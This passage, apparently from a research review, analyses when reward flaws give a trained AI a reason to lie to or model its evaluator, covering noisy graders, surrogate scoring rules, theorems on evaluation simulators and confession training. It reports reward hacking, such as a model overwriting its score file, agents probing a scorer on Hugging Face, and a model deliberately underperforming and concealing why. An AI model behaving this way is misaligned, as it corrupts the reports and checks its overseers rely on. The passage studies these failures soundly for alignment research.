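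Under the original table, Qwen2.5-14B first told everyone the truth and later lied to everyone. Under the corrected table, it lied to rivals 99.6 per cent of the time and told allies the truth 99.4 per cent of the time. That fits the calculation, but the payoffs can't explain everything, because Gemma-2-9B learned the intended behaviour even under the original table. Two other models told allies the truth but gave rivals the same answer every time, which was false about half the time only because the secret value was 0 about as often as 1. Jayabahu suggests that the payoff for lying to everyone may have contributed to the failures, but says the experiments don't establish the cause.

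## Which reward flaws pay for modelling or misleading the evaluator?

Only some reward flaws give an agent a reason to lie or to study its evaluator. A designer can't identify these flaws from the evaluator's error rate, because it doesn't show whether the agent can predict the errors.

### Random errors

Suppose a faulty program adds a random number to every reward, whatever the agent reports. This changes the expected reward for every report by the same amount, so it creates no misreport gain. It also creates no evaluator-modelling gain, because the same report would still be best even if the agent could predict the number.

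Errors in an answer key are different, because they change which answers earn the reward. Suppose a careless typist flips 10 per cent of the labels for a set of yes-or-no questions, at random. An agent that gives "yes" a probability of $p$ expects the key to say "yes" with probability

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p,$$

which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. Under right-or-wrong grading, the likeliest answer is therefore still the best one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general formula. Let $e_0$ be the probability that a grader marks a wrong answer right, $e_1$ the probability that it marks a right answer wrong, and $R^*$ the reward from a perfect grader. The expected reward is then

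$$e_0+(1-e_0-e_1)R^*.$$

Random grading errors narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, but they reverse it only if the rate of marking right answers wrong and the rate of marking wrong answers right add up to more than 1.

Training can often succeed despite such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. In one, the researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the training questions, and a seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 per cent, so noise can harm training without giving the agent any reason to lie.

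Probability reports are more sensitive to label noise. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, an agent that believes the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 expects the noisy label to be "yes" with probability 0.82. Under the Brier rule, it expects a score of -0.1540 if it reports 0.9 and -0.1476 if it reports 0.82, so it gains 0.0064 by understating its confidence. For a belief $p$ and a flip rate $e$, the gain is $e^2(2p-1)^2$, which is at most 0.01 at this flip rate.

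This calculation assumes that the agent knows the flip rate. Suppose instead that half of all typists make no errors and the other half flip 20 per cent of labels. An agent that can't tell which kind of typist prepared the key still reports 0.82. An agent that can tell reports 0.9 for the error-free typists and 0.74 for the others, and scores 0.0064 more on average because it models the evaluator.

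### Surrogate scoring rules

A designer who knows the error rates can remove the incentive to understate confidence. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, do this by adapting a method for training models on noisy labels. Let $S$ be any strictly proper rule and $z$ the noisy label, where $e_0$ is now the chance that the label is 1 when the event didn't happen and $e_1$ the chance that it is 0 when the event did. The surrogate rule pays

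$$\begin{aligned}
R(r,z=1)&=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(r,1)-e_1\,S(r,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},\\
R(r,z=0)&=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(r,0)-e_0\,S(r,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.
\end{aligned}$$

When both error rates are 10 per cent, a label of 1 pays $1.125\,S(r,1)-0.125\,S(r,0)$, and a label of 0 pays the same with the two scores exchanged. If the event happens, the label is 1 nine times in ten, so the average payment is

$$0.9\,[1.125\,S(r,1)-0.125\,S(r,0)]+0.1\,[1.125\,S(r,0)-0.125\,S(r,1)]=S(r,1).$$

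The same cancellation occurs if the event doesn't happen. On average the agent receives the score the true outcome would have given it, so honesty is again the best strategy. The table applies this to the Brier rule and the agent with a belief of 0.9.

| Report | Payment if label is 1 | Payment if label is 0 | Expected surrogate score | Expected ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (honest) | 0.090 | -0.910 | -0.0900 | -0.1540 |
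| 0.82 | 0.048 | -0.752 | -0.0964 | -0.1476 |

The correction makes the scores noisier. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the honest agent's score has about 2.6 times the variance it would have with true outcomes. If the typist flipped 40 per cent of the labels, the figure would be about 68 times.

The designer also needs the right error rates. If the designer corrects for a 20 per cent error rate when the true rate is 10 per cent, the agent with a belief of 0.9 does best by claiming certainty. This gains the agent about 0.017, more than twice the gain without any correction.

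If nobody knows the error rates, a designer may be able to estimate them from several people's reports. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use three frequencies: how often one report says "yes", how often two reports on the same question both do, and how often three do. The designer can work out the error rates from these if they know which answer is right more often, the questions are similar, and people's errors are independent given the true answer. The last condition is the weakest, because people who all made the same mistakes would always agree, and the method would estimate that they make none. Liu and colleagues tested a later version on 14 sets of human forecasts, where its scores tracked true accuracy better than those of other peer prediction schemes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a trial of the technique with forecasters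 whose questions might never be settled.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applied the same correction to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues used it to train language models and found that correcting the rewards before running GRPO has no effect. The correction only shifts and stretches a right-or-wrong reward, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards undoes both changes. They therefore apply the correction after the rescaling. This can improve training, but it doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward, because the random errors hadn't changed that either.

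### Two graders with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical graders mark yes-or-no answers, and each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. The agent knows every right answer. One grader's errors are unrelated to anything the agent can see, so no strategy earns more from this grader than answering honestly, which earns 0.90 points per question.

The other grader always makes mistakes on the same kind of question, such as those with a double negative. An evaluation simulator, an agent that recognises these questions, can answer them wrongly and the rest correctly. Its average reward is then 1.00, which is 0.10 more than an honest agent gets. The misreport gain is a full point on each of the 100 questions and zero on the others. The evaluator-modelling gain is also 0.10 on average, since an agent that couldn't recognise the questions would do best by being honest. A designer who only measured accuracy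 would rate the two graders equally.

Partial knowledge of the grader's errors may not help the agent, because the agent gains from a wrong answer only if it thinks the grader is more likely than not to be mistaken.

| What the agent can recognise | Questions it answers wrongly | Average reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 questions that include all 100 errors | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 150 questions that include all 100 errors | 150 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
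| Exactly the 100 errors | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Surrogate scoring increases the gain from misreporting when the agent can predict the label errors. Liu and colleagues prove that their rule is strictly proper only if, given the truth, the label is independent of what the agent has observed. Suppose the agent with a belief of 0.9 knows exactly which labels are wrong. Under the ordinary Brier rule, it reports 0.1 on those questions and gains an average of 0.064 per question over the whole set. Under the surrogate rule, its best reports are 0 where the label is wrong and 1 where it is right, and the average gain rises to 0.09.

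Random errors in preference labels can lead to predictable errors in the reward. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers fitted reward models to human preferences after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. With clean labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16. With half the labels swapped, which left only noise to learn from, the correlation was 0.39. The reward model stays fixed while a policy trains against it, so the policy can learn to exploit such a preference for length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters' errors lean in one direction, the reward model is likely to learn them too.

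Answer keys written by a model pose a similar problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model on a key made up entirely of its own wrong answers, which were easy for it to match. Its average reward was 149 per cent higher than on correct answers, but its accuracy on a standard test was 9 per cent lower. Corrections designed for random errors brought no significant improvement when half the key was wrong in this way.

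Such a key doesn't necessarily reward lying at first, because a model that still believes its old mistake is honest when it repeats it. If the model later works out the right answer, the key rewards it for giving the wrong one, and the misreport gain on that question can rise from zero to a full point without any change in the reward.

### Flaws that don't reward lying

A bonus for a grader's favourite layout, as in the earlier example, creates an evaluator-modelling gain but no misreport gain, because any answer can be written as a list or in paragraphs.

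Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme flaw of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and then its arithmetic improved. Learning about the grader increased the model's reward, but the model had nothing to gain by giving a wrong answer.

In other runs the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword. An honest agent can add the word and earn the full reward, so the misreport gain is zero. The evaluator-modelling gain is 0.20 for an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and would never use the word by chance. But the reward no longer depends on the answer, so the agent has no incentive to be right. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6 per cent accuracy with a correct grader, 64.3 per cent when the keyword was "Certainly"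 and 0.6 per cent when it was "python". The model rewarded for "python" had learned to write something like a program, followed by an arbitrary number.

Lenient grading can reward lying if the agent is unsure of the answer. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. An agent that knows the answer gains nothing from this, but one that thinks the answer is equally likely to be 10,000 or 10,002 can report 10,001, which it knows to be wrong, and be sure of full marks. An honest answer scores 0.5 on average, so the misreport gain is 0.5.

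The misreport gain covers only reports, so it doesn't detect faults that an agent can exploit through other actions. Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but by mistake it can edit the file that stores its score, and it writes in full marks. The agent hasn't told anyone anything false, and if no one reads its closing message, it can even admit the edit there and keep the reward. A designer could count every action as part of the report, but would then have to say which actions are honest, and the agent's beliefs about the program don't determine that.

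In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the programming problems. Designers have to inspect the software for such faults and limit what the agent can change.

The table lists the gains in average reward per question, assuming that the agent knows the rate of any random errors. The row on unchecked claims uses the earlier example of an agent whose code fails three of ten tests.

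| Flaw | Misreport gain | Evaluator-modelling gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random number added to every reward | 0 | 0 |
| Random errors in 10% of labels, right-or-wrong grading | 0 | 0 |
| The same errors, Brier rule, belief of 0.9 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| The same errors, surrogate Brier rule | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable errors on 10% of questions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for the grader's favourite layout | 0 | 0.10 |
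| Keyword that makes any answer pass, agent right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.20 |
| One point for each test the agent claims to have passed | 3 | 0 |
| Score file that the agent can edit | Not defined | Not defined |

### Can a designer know whether errors are predictable?

A designer can estimate a grader's error rate from a sample of questions with known answers. The predictability of those errors is harder to measure, because it depends on the agent as well as the grader.

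One approach is to train a separate model to predict the grader's mistakes from what the agent sees. If it can pick out questions on which the grader is wrong more often than right, lying earns more reward than honesty on those questions. If it can't, a more capable agent might still be able to, so this test, like a search for misreports, gives only a lower bound on the gain from lying.

Which flaws reward modelling or misleading the evaluator can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, and they only hypothesise that graders with reference answers deteriorate in the same way. More direct evidence comes from models rewarded for matching their own majority answer. In one such run, the share of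 correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent over about 260 training steps while the average reward kept rising.

Egashira and colleagues found that a grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how training turns out. One of their graders accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and its false positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 steps. When they narrowed the range to one side of the right answer, the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a grader's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

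A designer may also be able to make errors less predictable by withholding information. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which organisations receive rewards for contributing data to a shared model. Contributors who know the test set can earn more by discarding data that doesn't match it, so the proposed scheme keeps the test set secret.

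The equivalent for graders is to choose one at random after the agent has answered. Suppose three graders each make predictable errors on a different 10 per cent of the questions. The right answer still has a two in three chance of earning the point on any question that one of them gets wrong. An agent that answers honestly still averages 0.90 points per question, but no other strategy now averages more.

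This works only if the graders make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If all three graders are wrong on the same questions, the designer's choice of grader makes no difference, and the evaluation simulator still earns 1.00.

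## Does an incentive-compatible reward train an honest model?

An incentive-compatible reward makes honesty a best strategy, but training may not find that strategy. What the model learns depends on which outputs it tried during training and how it generalizes to questions outside training.

### Reward as reinforcement

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against the common expectation that very capable trained agents will seek reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward signal without eating pizza than eat pizza without the signal. Turner sees reward as strengthening whatever led to the rewarded output, which leaves open what the trained agent will pursue.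 A model rewarded for correct answers might learn to value correctness, or might just get into the habit of checking its work.

Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly from sampled outputs and their rewards, without first learning to predict what an action will lead to. Many of the experiments described earlier used GRPO, which is one of these methods.

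*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that followed the essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward for each action and takes the one with the highest prediction. Part of the dispute is about words, because an algorithm can select policies for their reward even if none of those policies has reward as a goal. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They may have valued the score itself or only learned that knowing how the scorer works helps.

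The misreport gain gives an agent that seeks reward a reason to lie. If the agent doesn't seek reward, the gain still measures how strongly training reinforces a lie each time the policy produces one.

### How quickly a gain takes effect

Suppose a policy answers a question with either its honest report or one particular misreport, which it gives with probability $q$. Let $\theta$ be the misreport's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, and fix the honest report's logit at zero. Then

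$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},\qquad \frac{dq}{d\theta}=q(1-q).$$

If the honest report earns $R_h$ and the misreport earns $g$ more, the expected reward is $R_h+qg$. Its gradient, which tells the algorithm how far to move the logit, is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big(R_h+qg\big)=q(1-q)\,g.$$

The gain is therefore scaled by $q(1-q)$, which is tiny when the policy almost never misreports. The values in the table hold if each training step adds the exact gradient to the logit, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

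| Gain | Starting probability of the misreport | First gradient | Steps until it is as common as honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.021 | about 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |

The small gain on a common misreport takes effect far sooner than the large gain on a rare one. The optimum is the same in all three rows, so it doesn't show what a few hundred training steps would produce.

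Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes rare misreports even harder to find. If a policy misreports once in a million answers and the algorithm samples 64 answers per step, a misreport turns up about once in 15,600 steps. The other steps provide no information about how much extra reward it would earn. But a model uses the same parameters for every question, so a lie that is rare on one topic may become common if training rewards similar lies on another.

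Rare lies also disappear slowly when honesty earns more reward. If a lie lowers the reward by 1 point and the policy tells it once in 1,000 answers, training takes about 1,000 steps to halve the lie's frequency and about 2,000 more to halve it again. If developers add a bonus for varied outputs, lies may never disappear completely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a proof that, with such a bonus, every action keeps a positive probability in the limit.

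The algorithm can also change how much the size of the gain matters. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the gain here, as it cancelled the size of the penalty in the experiments with confidence thresholds. If the reward varies only between these two reports, its standard deviation is $g\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so in a large group of samples the gradient becomes $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, whatever the gain. A designer who plans to tolerate small gains should therefore check how the algorithm scales rewards.

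### A causal diagram of the agent and its evaluator

The gradient applies to questions included in training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues also ask what a trained agent will do on other questions. They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph with circles for facts about the world, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent observes the fact before deciding.

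In the diagram for their weather reporter, sunshine has arrows to the readings but none to the reward, because the developers can't observe it. A fact is latent for someone who can't observe it directly, so it can be latent for one party and not another. For example, Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from Uranus's orbit, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

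Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the true situation and another for the agent's beliefs about it. They represent a change of circumstances, such as weather reports from a hotter country, as a change in the probabilities of some variables. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for every such change, and it is *robustly capable* if that policy always has the highest expected reward. Suppose a second weather station checks the agent's answers, and the agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable agent will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

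Their first main result, Theorem 4.1, shows that honest answers are also truthful if the agent's observations settle the answer and the agent is capable enough. The proof uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which states that an agent close to optimal under every change to its environment must have a nearly correct causal model of that environment. If the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta$, the errors in its probabilities are at most $C\delta$ for some constant $C$. When the observations settle the answer, the correct answer has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least $1-C\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough to make this more than one half, the agent's best guess is always correct.

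These conditions exclude many ordinary questions. The referee who relies on fallible linesmen doesn't meet them, because his information doesn't determine the correct call. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover forecasts that influence events.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable

Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who rewards answers that match their own best guess. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict on some training question differs from the most likely truth. On such a question, matching the verdict earns more than answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues conclude that, in that case, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator.

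Under right-or-wrong grading, this condition means that an agent with accurate beliefs has a positive misreport gain. The grader who misjudges every question that contains a double negative makes learnable mistakes if the agent can recognise those questions well enough to expect a mistake.

The theorem covers every robustly capable agent because such an agent has, by definition, the best possible policy. With the double-negative grader, an honest agent earns less reward than a simulator, so it doesn't count as robustly capable. Real training could still stop at the honest policy, especially if the model rarely gives wrong answers to double-negative questions.

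### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Theorem 5.2 most directly limits what incentive compatibility can achieve. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training data is right. After training, developers want the model to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that reports whether the code works and a model that predicts the engineer's label would have earned the same reward on every training example, but would give different answers on code with these subtle faults.

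To prove the theorem, Friedl and colleagues compare a reward for true answers with a reward for matching the evaluator. If the evaluator never errs in training, the same policies are optimal under both. An agent that pursues the second reward everywhere is therefore optimal in training, but becomes dishonest wherever the evaluator would be wrong. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce this agent.

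A designer could calculate the misreport gain and the evaluator-modelling gain exactly, find that both are zero on the training questions, and still train an evaluation simulator. Collecting more examples that the engineer can label correctly wouldn't help, because an honest model and an evaluation simulator give the same answers to all of them.

### Is training indifferent between equally capable agents?

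The proof depends heavily on assuming indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once we grant that an honest agent and a simulator do equally well in training, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proof also doesn't show how likely a simulator is. The theorem's standard is certainty, so a method that produced honest models 99 times in 100 would still fail it.

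In practice, training methods are more likely to produce some policies than others, even when the policies are equally successful. Training starts from a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, and some changes to that model are easier to make than others. This might favour honesty, because a simulator has to model the evaluator as well as the question, while an honest agent only needs to model the question. It might also favour simulation, because a language model's early training consists largely of predicting what people would write. These arguments don't establish how likely either outcome is, and the balance may differ between models.

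Developers can also make training less ambiguous, for example by planting subtle faults in some of the code and labeling it correctly. A model that predicted an unaided engineer's judgment would then lose reward. But a model that predicted what the developers know, including the planted faults, would still earn full reward, and it would be wrong about faults that nobody planted or found.

The theorem covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could provide feedback using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the agent and developers use different variables, it may be hard even to define an honest answer to the developers' question.

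### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the reward for honesty from every other reward. After a model answers a request, it receives another message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward for cheating and can get more reward by admitting that it cheated.

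OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The total includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so 4.4 per cent understates the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for instance, it would have concealed or overlooked 22 per cent of its misbehaviour.

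The judge that grades a model's confessions can also make mistakes, so the model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on whether deception or honesty is more likely to be rewarded. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader earns more reward on average. But even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession would earn more as long as it passed more than half the time. They expect this to be common, because a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, and the judge can easily check it.

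The misreport gain depends on how often a lie passes compared with an honest confession. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write text whose sentences had specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. During training, the judge caught fewer of the faulty answers, but confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

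The incentive reverses when a fault is hard to find and hard to explain. Suppose the judge would notice a subtle fault only 2 per cent of the time, but would misunderstand and reject an honest confession of it 10 per cent of the time. Concealment then passes with probability 0.98 and honesty with probability 0.90, so the misreport gain is 0.08. The designer could subtract points whenever the judge catches a concealed fault, but the penalty would have to exceed 4 points to favour honesty, and it would have to be larger still for faults that are harder to find.

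The accuracy of confessions is also an imperfect measure of honesty. OpenAI reports that most failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Those confessions were honest but inaccurate. Training a model to check its work more thoroughly would make its confessions more accurate even if the model became no more honest.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions became less forthright in one test, where the model could read that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent, and it sometimes answered wrongly on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying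 to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. They also point out that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about and leave out what the developers didn't know to ask.

### Honest in training, dishonest elsewhere

Developers can also teach a model to report honestly on itself by having it imitate examples, without a reward. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes, then questioned them about hidden objectives they had received in other tasks. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when questioning detects every hidden objective without false alarms. The trained model scored 0.98, while the untrained model lied and scored 0.

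The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. In the original method, the model answers a factual question, half the time with a wrong answer that the researchers supplied, and then says truthfully whether it was right. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, replaced the supplied wrong answers with mistakes that the model, GPT-4.1, had made itself. The model trained on its own mistakes also learned to admit mistakes in the training format, but the two models behaved differently when the researchers told them to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake.

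The researchers measured how much more often each model confessed after a wrong answer than after a right one. The gap was 48 points for the model trained on supplied mistakes and 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes, which was no better than before training. But training on supplied mistakes also made the model much less accurate. On questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, it was wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the other model. The researchers couldn't explain why one kind of honesty transferred and the other didn't. They tested whether the model learned little from its own mistakes because it believed them, but training on mistakes it had rarely made worked no better than training on those it made most often. They used only one model and mostly one training run for each version.

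These were imitation experiments, so they don't test Theorem 5.2 directly, but they illustrate the ambiguity behind it because two models that looked honest in the training format behaved very differently under pressure to conceal. Honesty rewards also transfer unevenly. Models trained with RLCR were much less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, and the truth-serum reward reduced sycophancy in only some models.

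How the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour may also affect what a model learns from the reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes inoculation prompting, an Anthropic technique that explicitly allows cheating during training to keep the model from behaving maliciously elsewhere. This permission doesn't change how much reward cheating earns, so if the technique works, two training runs with identical misreport gains can produce models that behave differently afterwards.
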